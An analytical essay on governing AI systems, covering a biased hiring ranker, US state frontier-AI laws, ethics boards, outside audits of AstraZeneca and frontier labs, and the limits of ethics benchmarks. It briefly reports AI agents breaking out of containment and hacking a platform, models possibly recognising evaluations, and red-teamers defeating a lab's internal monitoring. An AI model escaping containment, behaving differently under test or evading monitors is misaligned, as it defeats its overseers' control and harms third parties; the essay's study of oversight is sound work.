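The officer can stop only the retailer from using the system, and other shops have bought it too, so she tells the supplier. Its developers find that an update in January caused the program to infer gaps from job dates. The supplier's internal auditor finds that a developer had reported this in February, and that her manager had put it on a list of improvements for the summer. The supplier withdraws the version from all its customers. Once the AI Act's rules for hiring systems apply, a supplier with reason to think its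 system breaks them will have to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The retailer's board has recruiters reread the 370 rejected applications, offers interviews for jobs that are still open and decides what to pay applicants whose jobs are no longer open.

Few complaints would go this well, and the process began only because somebody complained. Rejected applicants rarely know how the system ranked anyone else. If one in 200 of them complains, there is a 16% chance that nobody in this group of 370 does. A monthly comparison of applicants with and without career gaps would probably have exposed the fault in February, when the developer reported it. A duty to keep looking for faults is therefore much more useful if it applies even when nobody has complained.

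The officer's power to suspend the system matters just as much. Without it, she would have had to persuade the operations director, who would bear the cost of a suspension and gain little from it. Even with that power, she might hesitate if her salary and promotion depended on him.

### What California and New York require

California and New York have passed laws that require some of these arrangements, but only from companies that develop the most powerful AI models and only for extreme risks. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was amended in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500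 million.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires such a developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company assesses its models, decides whether to release them, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents and makes sure staff carry all this out. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same list, but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject.

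Both laws leave the content of the framework largely to the company. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. However, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation in California, and in New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The fines partly answer Mittelstadt's complaint that a company can sign up to ethical commitments at no cost. But they also give companies a reason to promise less, and $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have these duties.

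Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in New York. The New York period starts when the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has happened. Under both laws, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

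California's AI safety law defines an incident narrowly. The definition includes, for example, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said that this did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, supports the law's approach but recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

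California's law is stronger on whistleblowing. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This gives the board a regular source of information that managers don't control. But the channel is for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. An employee who notices a danger while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's final act omits whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

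Stricter rules may follow. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked California's agencies for recommendations on kill switches, wider incident reporting and mandatory independent checks, and in November the state released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits.

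None of this would help the rejected applicant. Even if the retailer's supplier were a large frontier developer, unfair rankings wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. She couldn't claim the fines either, since only the attorney general can seek them in California, and New York's act creates no right for individuals to sue over violations. But lawmakers could apply the same model to hiring systems, with a published framework on fairness, fines for breaking it and a deadline for reporting a fault like the January update.

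### Rules without reflection

Critics of corporate governance doubt that companies can regulate themselves ethically. In *What is AI Ethics?*, Alpsancar (2023) argues that self-regulation reduces ethics to setting rules in codes of conduct, following them in design, and checking compliance through boards and audits. All three require people to reflect on whether the rules are right, but companies give them little room to do so. The retailer's compliance officer enforced a rule that career gaps should not count against applicants for certain jobs, but nobody was responsible for asking whether a machine should rank applicants at all.

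Alpsancar also draws on research in Silicon Valley by Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, which found that companies employ ethics staff mainly to avoid bad publicity, lawsuits and regulation. Such staff can improve a product but can't easily oppose it, because their work must not threaten profits. Gesser and colleagues mention reports of AI ethics leaders who lost their jobs, resigned or brought whistleblower claims.

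The most serious part of Alpsancar's criticism concerns people outside the company. Citizens of a democracy have a say in making the law, can break it for a good reason, such as ignoring a red light to help someone lying in the road, and can challenge it in court. An applicant has no say in the rules of the ranking, can't get round them and often doesn't know what they are. Better governance changes who in the company decides about her, but it doesn't necessarily give her a say.

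A defender can reply that companies act faster than legislatures, which Alpsancar accepts as a key advantage of self-regulation. The retailer suspended its ranking nine days after the complaint, and an outside regulator would probably have taken longer. A company can also give applicants a voice by putting some of them on its ethics board, though two well-known cases suggest that it can later take that voice away.

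In March 2019 Google announced a council of outside experts to advise it on AI ethics. Staff and the public criticised the council's membership and remit, and Google dissolved it just over a week later. The case shows how easily a company can end a board that exists only by the company's decision. It is poor evidence about whether ethics boards give good advice, because the council never had time to review anything. Delacroix and Wagner suspect that the real purpose of many such boards is to hold off regulation.

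Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, is a more informative case because its ethics board had a record. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to develop such drones for use in schools. Within days nine board members had resigned and Axon had paused the project. The board's advice had an effect when Axon was inclined to take it, but in the case of the drones, the members' public resignations apparently had more effect than their vote.

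Supporters of ethics boards can answer that these boards were badly designed. A company could give its board fixed terms, its own budget, a right to publish its advice and the power to delay a release. Meta partly did this with its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and is financially independent of it. But Alpsancar reports the criticism that this board draws attention to individual posts and away from the algorithms that choose what people see. The retailer could set up an equally independent board to hear appeals against rankings, but that board might treat each applicant well without ever discussing whether to keep the system.

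Liability is harder for a company to shape to its own advantage, because courts decide it. The applicant might argue that a penalty for career gaps is indirect sex discrimination, since more women than men take time off to care for relatives. To show this, she would need figures on the other applicants, which the retailer and its supplier hold. In her case, the compliance officer looked at the figures and told the truth about them. If the retailer had replied that it had investigated and found nothing wrong, she could not have checked.

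## The case for outside audits

An outside auditor with access to the figures on other applicants could have checked for her by comparing people with and without career gaps, and could have published the result whether or not the retailer liked it. People who favour outside audits think such scrutiny can give buyers and applicants much of what they want from a certificate, without anyone having to declare a system ethical.

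*Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) describes ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an organisation's or a system's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. Mökander and Floridi call it "a process, not a destination", in which the auditor keeps monitoring what the system does and the developers use the findings in their next redesign. They want the auditor to find the values that a system already embodies and show them to people who can change the system. They don't try to turn ethics into a complete set of rules.

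For example, an auditor might show that the retailer's system treats uninterrupted employment as a sign of reliability. The system may have learned this from the past hiring decisions the supplier trained it on, without anyone deciding that it should. Once the developers know, they have to defend the assumption or remove it, and the auditor leaves that decision to them.

This approach fits well with the argument that ethical review has no fixed end. A new fact can overturn a final verdict, but an auditor who expects to return can add it to the next report. The drawback is that the rejected applicant gets no final verdict. She can learn what the system rewards, how it ranks people like her and whether this matches the retailer's stated principles, but she will have to judge for herself whether the ranking was right.

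Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, insist that the auditor be independent of the ordinary chain of command. An internal auditor can meet that condition and still depend on the company for her salary, and this dependence is the main reason to bring in an outsider.

### Three kinds of audit

Mökander and colleagues recommend combining three kinds of audit. A functionality audit examines the reasoning behind a system's decisions, including why it makes them at all. The hiring system's auditor would ask what a high rank is supposed to predict and why a career gap should count against an applicant. If the supplier answers that people with gaps leave their jobs sooner, but has never compared how long people with and without gaps stay, the auditor can report, without running the program, that the supplier has no evidence for the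 penalty.

In a code audit, the auditor reads the source code. She might notice that although the team hid the career gap from the scoring program, the program still receives the start and end dates of every job and could calculate the gap from them. She couldn't tell from the code alone whether it does, because the scoring rule consists of numerical weights learned from past applications, which few people could interpret. Some software estimates how much each input contributed to a score, but Mökander and colleagues note that it may not reveal when an innocent-looking input stands in for a protected characteristic. A large contribution from "end date of last job" could reflect a preference for recent experience or a penalty for taking time off to care for someone.

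An impact audit covers the effects of a system's decisions, including how severe and how common they are. Here the auditor would find, as the retailer's compliance officer did, that far too few applicants with long career gaps reached the top fifth of the list. She would also look at what happens to applicants after they are scored, because a small drop in score can end an applicant's chance of getting the job if it takes them out of the top fifth.

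An impact audit would expose the harm, but finding a possible cause would take a code audit, which could not show harm on its own. Mökander and colleagues also warn against looking only for malfunctions, citing research that traces most serious errors in such systems to flawed requirements rather than mistakes in the code. If the retailer asked for a ranking that saves recruiters from reading four-fifths of the applications, the code may be doing exactly what the retailer wanted.

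An auditor can still be misled, because systems may behave differently when tested. Mökander and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that manipulated its diesel cars' exhaust during official tests. Frequent updates are a more ordinary problem, since a team that works in two-week sprints may replace the version the auditor is examining before she finishes. Tools that take snapshots of a program during development can help her follow the changes, but she can't audit future versions.

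### The audit at AstraZeneca

For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) spent 12 months observing AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with more than 76,000 employees, as it prepared for and went through one of these audits. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, some more than once.

AstraZeneca published five ethical principles for its use of data and AI in November 2020. Auditors from a professional services firm, which the study doesn't name, used these principles as their criteria. In the last quarter of 2021, they examined how the company governed AI as a whole and then looked more closely at selected projects. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, even though the auditors ran no technical tests on any AI model. One employee could not see what the auditors' questions about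 assumptions and documentation had to do with AI. For a supplier with 40 staff, supporting an audit of that size would take roughly one employee's work for a full year.

Most of the difficulties were typical of introducing a new policy in a large company. Staff disagreed about what counted as AI, and one manager whose group did large-scale statistical analysis insisted it had no AI projects. AstraZeneca dealt with this by listing examples. The rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not a standard statistical test. This was practical, but it made a full inventory of AI systems hard to assemble. Without one, the auditors depended on the business to choose which projects they examined in depth. That is a serious weakness in an outside audit, because a clean report on projects the company chose is poor evidence about the others.

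Different parts of AstraZeneca also understood risk differently. Research staff tended to think of harm to patients, while sales staff tended to think of money and contracts. The company took over six months to write its principles and another year to spread them through the business. When the auditors arrived, some employees still didn't know about the document that explained how to apply them.

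When the auditors asked about the data behind one system from an outside supplier, a participant replied that AstraZeneca had no access to the data and that the auditors would have to ask its partner. The retailer bought its ranking system, so an auditor who examined only the retailer might get the same answer.

Mökander and Floridi conclude that the main difficulties of ethics-based auditing mirror those of corporate governance. This is a reason not to treat audits as a substitute for governance, because an auditor needs someone inside the company who knows which systems it runs, keeps the records and can get data from suppliers. The audit they studied also improved governance. It led managers to discuss the principles with their teams, and it led business areas to find ways to show that they followed them, although some staff worried that passing the audit was becoming the aim.

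Mökander and Floridi set out to describe the difficulties of auditing rather than measure its effects, so their study doesn't show whether AstraZeneca's AI systems treated anyone better afterwards. They disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship. They also accept that auditors who examine only a company's processes can verify claims about how it manages quality, but not claims about the effects a self-learning system may have over time.

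### How much assurance an audit gives

Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, warns that audit claims are hard to verify while people have no shared understanding of what an audit involves. For example, two suppliers could both truthfully advertise that an outside auditor had examined their hiring systems, even if one auditor read policy documents for a week and the other tested the system on 10,000 applications.

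Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale that would show readers how far to trust an audit. They focus on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI, and on risks such as cyberattacks, unintended behaviour, the theft of models and addiction to AI. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including systems that only its staff use, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it.

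The scale has four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine more of the organisation. At the highest, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues regard level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. For the leading developers, they recommend level 2 as a near-term goal, where auditors see more non-public information and depend less on the company's statements. They don't think anyone can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

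An audit's level describes how thoroughly the auditor checked, so a level 2 audit could still end in a damning report. AstraZeneca's audit would probably rank low, since the auditors relied on interviews and sample documents. A buyer who knew the level was low would give a favourable finding less weight.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when one of them fails, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. In the retailer's case, such a finding would have lapsed when the supplier updated the program in January, two months before the compliance officer suspended the ranking.

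A review from October 2026 shows how much depends on the auditor's reasons. In August, Anthropic had published its *Risk Report* (2026) on the risks from its own models. Part of the report concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic builds its case from a series of claims, for instance that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways it might be wrong. One is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

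Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. They described their review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

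A certificate might give only the rating "risk: low" and omit the reason for it, which is the most useful part. Risk that is low because the safeguards are good may stay low as the models improve, but if it is low because the models can't yet do much damage, somebody has to assess it again for every more capable model.

### What auditors can see and publish

An auditor can usually examine only what the company lets her see. Mökander and colleagues concede that ethics-based auditing is infeasible unless the company cooperates or the law strongly compels it to. Companies have some good reason to limit access, because an auditor's files can leak. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in 2026 and later probed its public infrastructure, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident.

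Auditors can answer that even limited access has revealed weaknesses nobody could have found by reading what AI companies publish. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported similar results at OpenAI, where one of its staff had worked with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

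Both companies have since agreed to let assessors see more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

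In November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay before publication.

Anthropic's arrangement depends heavily on one organisation with a broad view, which may notice how weaknesses in different parts of the company combine. OpenAI's four assessors are less likely to all miss the same problem, but an agreed scope gives the company some influence over which questions they ask. For example, if the retailer's supplier agreed to an audit of how its system treats men and women, an auditor who came across the penalty for carers might find it outside her scope.

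Greater access has not always led to fuller publication. For the October review of the misalignment section, Anthropic could veto the whole text, yet it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments, including an improvement in methodology, but changed none of its conclusions. METR had much more access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

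So METR knew more when it wrote the second report, but its readers have to take more on trust. METR did have the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them. This is valuable because readers who know that something is missing can allow for it. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records another safeguard. Anthropic gave METR its draft both with and without redactions, so METR could see exactly what the public would not.

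Brundage and colleagues accept that public audit reports may be redacted. They would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a summary or a redacted version. Financial auditors have long examined records that investors never see, and investors rely on their conclusions. The proposed arrangement works only if the public trusts the auditor instead of the company, which makes the auditor's independence much more important.

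### Who pays the auditor

AstraZeneca commissioned the firm that audited it, as companies normally do. Suppose an auditor earns €60,000 a year from the retailer's supplier and hopes to keep the contract for another five years, worth €300,000 in total. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%, it would cost her 0.4 × €300,000 = €120,000 on average. She could avoid this loss without lying, by choosing an easier test or accepting an explanation that she would otherwise have checked.

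Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between the auditors and the industry, in either direction, would have to wait first. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. For hiring systems, a regulator could collect a fee from every supplier and assign the auditors itself, which would remove the €120,000 penalty for a critical report.

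The proposal also calls for a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Many of the proposal's signatories work for organisations that carry out assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably have more work if governments adopted it. That is a good reason to want overseers from other organisations, though not a reason to reject the proposal.

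An auditor can also be close to a company without taking its money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre alongside some of those companies' staff. Gyges doubts that METR could meet the standard for accountants, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but an evaluator could meet these conditions and still have friends at the company.

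METR's best answer to doubts about its independence is its record of public disagreement. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. A large budget can make an evaluator less dependent on any one company, though how much it helps depends on who provides the money.

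This record is a weaker answer to Gyges's other objections, which are that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic beyond what Anthropic grants it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges finds the comparison misleading because a bank's supervisor acts for a government regulator, and the bank can't remove the supervisor after an unwelcome report. METR can tell the public that Anthropic's evidence is inadequate, but it can't order the company to produce better evidence or delay a model.

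A legal duty to undergo audits would give outsiders a stronger position, because developers couldn't avoid auditors by declining to invite them. Illinois created such a duty with SB 315, signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

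An annual audit is better suited to a company's procedures than to its models, which may change several times between audits. Making audits mandatory does not by itself make auditors independent. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies generally do for financial audits, the auditors will still have a reason to keep their clients happy. The retailer's supplier would probably be exempt anyway, because the duty applies to large frontier developers.

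### What auditors compare a system with

Even a well-informed and independent auditor needs a standard to judge the system against, and AstraZeneca's auditors used the company's own principles. If the retailer's only principle were to treat applicants "consistently", an auditor could confirm that the system penalised every carer by the same amount and report full compliance. Ethics-based auditing is especially open to this objection because Mökander and colleagues let each organisation choose its own principles, so long as they are coherent and justifiable.

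Supporters of outside audits reply that auditors shouldn't settle moral disagreements for everyone else. An auditor has no special authority to choose among competing definitions of fairness, but she can require the company to say publicly which one it chose and why, and she can report whom the choice disadvantages. Mökander and colleagues hope that companies will then reach decisions that are imperfect but publicly defensible. This is a reasonable division of labour if somebody outside the company can object. An applicant who reads that the retailer uses "fairly" to mean only "consistently" can complain to a newspaper or her member of parliament, but she can't make the retailer adopt a better principle.

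Frontier developers also set many of their own criteria. Anthropic, for example, has an early warning threshold for risks from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. So two groups of experts with much of the same evidence could agree about the overall danger but disagree about whether the models met a criterion. The *Risk Report* also lists Anthropic's changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may change a threshold because the old one was poorly defined or because a new one is easier to meet, and an auditor who only checks compliance with the current version has no reason to ask why it changed.

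Brundage and colleagues would let auditors test a company's practices against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies, and define their own measures instead of accepting the ones the company prefers. This would deal with the retailer that promises only consistency if the industry has a better practice to compare it with, which a new field may not have.

Auditors can also look for problems that no criterion mentions, and asking open questions is a sensible way to do it. AstraZeneca's auditors asked what evidence would show that a system was fair, for example, instead of working through a list of yes-or-no questions. One of them said that the richest information came from listening to the answers and asking follow-up questions. But two auditors who ask different follow-up questions may reach different conclusions about the same system, and readers can't easily tell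 whether a conclusion reflects the system or the auditor. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, has said of the METR team at Anthropic that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

An auditor of hiring systems could run the same comparison of selection rates on every system, so that buyers could compare suppliers, and then ask the recruiters whether anything about their shortlists had surprised them. A recruiter might mention that people returning from a career break rarely seemed to appear near the top. The auditor would then have reason to test for a penalty against carers, even though neither the retailer nor its supplier had put carers on the list.

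## Whether ethics can be computed or benchmarked

If an auditor had a valid test of whether a hiring system is ethical, she would not have to ask recruiters open questions. A certificate could report the test result, and the supplier's team could run the test after every sprint and stop reviewing once the system passed. The argument that ethical review has no fixed end would then fail.

AI researchers usually test systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They use them to compare how well systems translate text or recognise objects in photographs, for example. In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics.

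### Where the right answers would come from

Some researchers have proposed moral dilemmas as test questions. In a well-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In a variant, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge. Most people say they would divert the trolley but not push. A utilitarian who counts only the total good would do both, while a follower of Kant would at least refuse to push. Philosophers use such cases to bring out disagreements between moral theories, so LaCroix and Luccioni think it is a mistake to treat them as questions with an answer key.

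Public opinion is another possible source of answers. In the Moral Machine, an online game, players saw unavoidable crashes involving a self-driving car and chose the more acceptable outcome, such as sparing the passengers or the pedestrians. A carmaker could score its software by how often its choices match the players'. LaCroix and Luccioni object that the score would measure agreement with a particular group of people, yet the carmaker could advertise its software as more ethical. A hiring benchmark could have the same problem. If 70% of recruiters would mark an applicant down for a five-year career gap, a system that did so every time would get a good score.

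LaCroix and Luccioni's deeper argument comes from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. Moral realists believe that there are moral facts, which do not depend on anyone's opinion. Error theorists believe that there are none and that all moral claims are therefore false. Emotivists believe that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false. If the error theorists or the emotivists are right, a benchmark has no moral facts to record. LaCroix and Luccioni claim that people who build ethics benchmarks take realism for granted even though philosophers still dispute it, but they don't claim that realism is false.

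This doesn't show that an ethics benchmark is impossible, only that we can't know whether one could record moral facts until we know whether such facts exist. LaCroix and Luccioni therefore add an argument that would hold even if they do. A system in use will encounter rare situations that its makers never put in any dataset, which researchers call the long tail, and a rare moral mistake can do great harm. Every benchmark has a long tail, though, so an ethics benchmark could still provide a useful measurement even if it can't guarantee that a system is ethical. A translation benchmark, for example, leaves out nearly all possible sentences, but people can still learn from it which of two systems translates better.

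People who disagree about metaethics still agree about many cases. A realist and an emotivist could both refuse to buy a system that rejects applicants because of their religion. A benchmark of such cases could expose some bad systems, but passing it would be little evidence that a system is ethical, because it would leave out the disputed cases.

LaCroix and Luccioni propose that researchers stop asking whether a system is ethical and instead ask how well it matches a stated set of values held by a stated group of people. Because values belong to someone, a researcher who uses the word has to say whose they are. The retailer might consult a panel of people returning to work and say that its system matches the value they place on equal access to jobs. An assessor could test this claim more easily than the claim that the system is ethical, and a reader would know whom the retailer had asked.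 But the retailer must still decide whose values count when the panel and the recruiters disagree, and a system can match bad values perfectly. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that somebody has to work out which values are appropriate, so their proposal makes the ethical question more explicit but doesn't answer it.

### Errors in the ETHICS benchmark

ETHICS, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is one of the most cited ethics benchmarks. It consists of short scenarios that crowdworkers labelled, some of them grouped by moral theory. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as academic philosophers, examined the quality of these labels in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*. They relabelled 100 randomly chosen prompts from each of the three categories based on moral theories.

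| Category | Prompts examined | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 100 | 19% had a label the philosophers disagreed with; 17% needed more context |
| Deontology (ethics of duty) | 100 | 18% did not test ethical reasoning; 8% needed more context |
| Virtue ethics | 100 | No rates given |

In the utilitarianism category, each prompt is a pair of scenarios, and the model has to rate the more pleasant one higher. A model that agreed with the two philosophers every time would score 81% on their sample, while one that reproduced the crowdworkers' labels, mistakes included, would score 100%. If the philosophers are right, a supplier that chose between these models by score would choose the worse of the two. In the deontology category, a model could answer 18% of the prompts correctly just by knowing what is physically impossible. Samples of 100 give only rough error rates, but even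 if the true rates were half as high, small differences between models would be hard to interpret.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also doubt that the categories measure what their names suggest. Many utilitarians care about more than pleasure. The deontology prompts test whether a model can follow rules, but rule utilitarians also follow rules, choosing those with the best consequences. They add that knowing moral theory doesn't make people behave well, and cite a review of more than 1,200 psychology papers, which found that researchers had learned much more about how people think about morality than about how they act. The retailer's system could include a language model with a perfect score on ETHICS and still penalise carers, because ranking CVs is a different task from answering questions about ethics.

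Better labellers could correct many of these errors, so the examination only partly supports the claim that benchmarking ethics is impossible. To call a label poor, the two philosophers must think some answers are better than others. They endorse a narrower point from an earlier draft of LaCroix and Luccioni's paper, that an ethical benchmark makes sense only relative to stated values and contexts.

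### Averaging moral opinions

The Allen Institute for AI went further in October 2021 when it released Delphi, a language model that produced a moral judgement on any situation a user typed in. Delphi's answer was "It's wrong" for killing a bear, but "It's okay" for killing a bear to save your child. So a model can reproduce at least some of the dependence on context that holists about reasons describe.

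Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, examined how Delphi's developers built it. The developers combined five existing datasets, including ETHICS. Three of the others came largely or wholly from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In the datasets that described the people who supplied the judgements, most were white Americans. Some of the judgements weren't moral. For example, Delphi answered "It's bad" when asked about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice.

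Talat and colleagues object mainly to averaging moral opinions. A crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox can be very accurate, and anyone can check it by weighing the ox, but there is no similar way to check an average moral opinion. In parts of Europe most people are prejudiced against Roma, and a model trained on their opinions could learn the prejudice. Greater accuracy would only make the model reproduce the prejudice more faithfully, so Talat and colleagues call such models "unsafe at any accuracy".

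This is a strong reason not to use popular opinion as the answer key. It gives less support to the claim that no answer key is possible, because anyone who says the majority is wrong about Roma thinks some other view is better.

Talat and colleagues also regard ethics as a continuing public debate, which automated judgements cut short. This objection applies to a score that ends a review. The rejected applicant can dispute a team's recorded reasons for its treatment of career gaps, but a score of "92% ethical" gives her little to dispute. The objection is weaker against research on what models output. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues note in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025) that millions of people already use chatbots and other AI systems to help them make decisions. Some of those decisions will be moral, so it is worth knowing what judgements the systems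 produce, even if no score could certify that the systems are ethical.

*Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) proposes a computational version of reflective equilibrium, which is more sophisticated than averaging people's judgements because a principle of equal treatment could correct a popular prejudice. But a good fit between judgements and principles shows only that they are coherent, and a different set might be equally coherent. Awad and colleagues expect their framework to deal with only part of the ethical challenge of AI.

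### The halting problem

If benchmarks fail, it is because people can't agree on the answers or can't write enough questions. Some people think there is also a mathematical obstacle, which would remain even if everyone agreed about ethics. They appeal to the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero will finish, but one that keeps adding one to a number, with no instruction to stop, will not. Turing proved that nobody can write a checker that examines any program and its input and always reports correctly whether the program will finish.

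The proof supposes that somebody has written a checker, a program that correctly determines whether any program would finish on a given input. We could then use the checker to build a troublemaker, which takes a program's text as input and runs the checker to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text. If the checker's answer is "finishes", the troublemaker runs forever. If the answer is "runs forever", the troublemaker stops. When we give the troublemaker its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the checker answers, so the checker is wrong about at least one program.

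Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, applies this result to machines that learn their moral principles from data. Passamonti imagines a military drone with three commitments: to destroy military targets, to minimise collateral damage and to respect international law. The drone is on course to strike an airbase when civilians gather beside the target, and its program must work out whether striking is still consistent with all three commitments. If this calculation never finishes, the drone will carry out the strike without its program having determined that it should. Passamonti argues from Turing's proof that no "Moral Checking Machine" can establish in advance that the program will always reach a decision. Passamonti concludes that such machines can't be moral agents, because a moral agent must be able to decide in every case.

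Turing proved that no checker can work for all possible programs, but the drone runs only one program. People can often prove that a particular program finishes, as with the countdown. Passamonti grants that many of the drone's decisions may be computable, but argues that nobody can know which, because nobody can interpret what the machine has learned. This confuses understanding what a program has learned with knowing how long it runs. A simple neural network with a million learned weights performs about a million multiplications for each input, whatever the values of the weights. Its designers may not know why it ranks one applicant above another, but they can still know that it will finish within a second.

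A time limit handles programs whose running time nobody can predict. The drone's designers could give the calculation two seconds and have the drone abort the strike if it has no result by then. In Passamonti's example, civilians die because the drone continues with its last plan by default, and the designers could have chosen a different default. A time limit ensures that the drone reaches a decision, but not that the decision is a good one.

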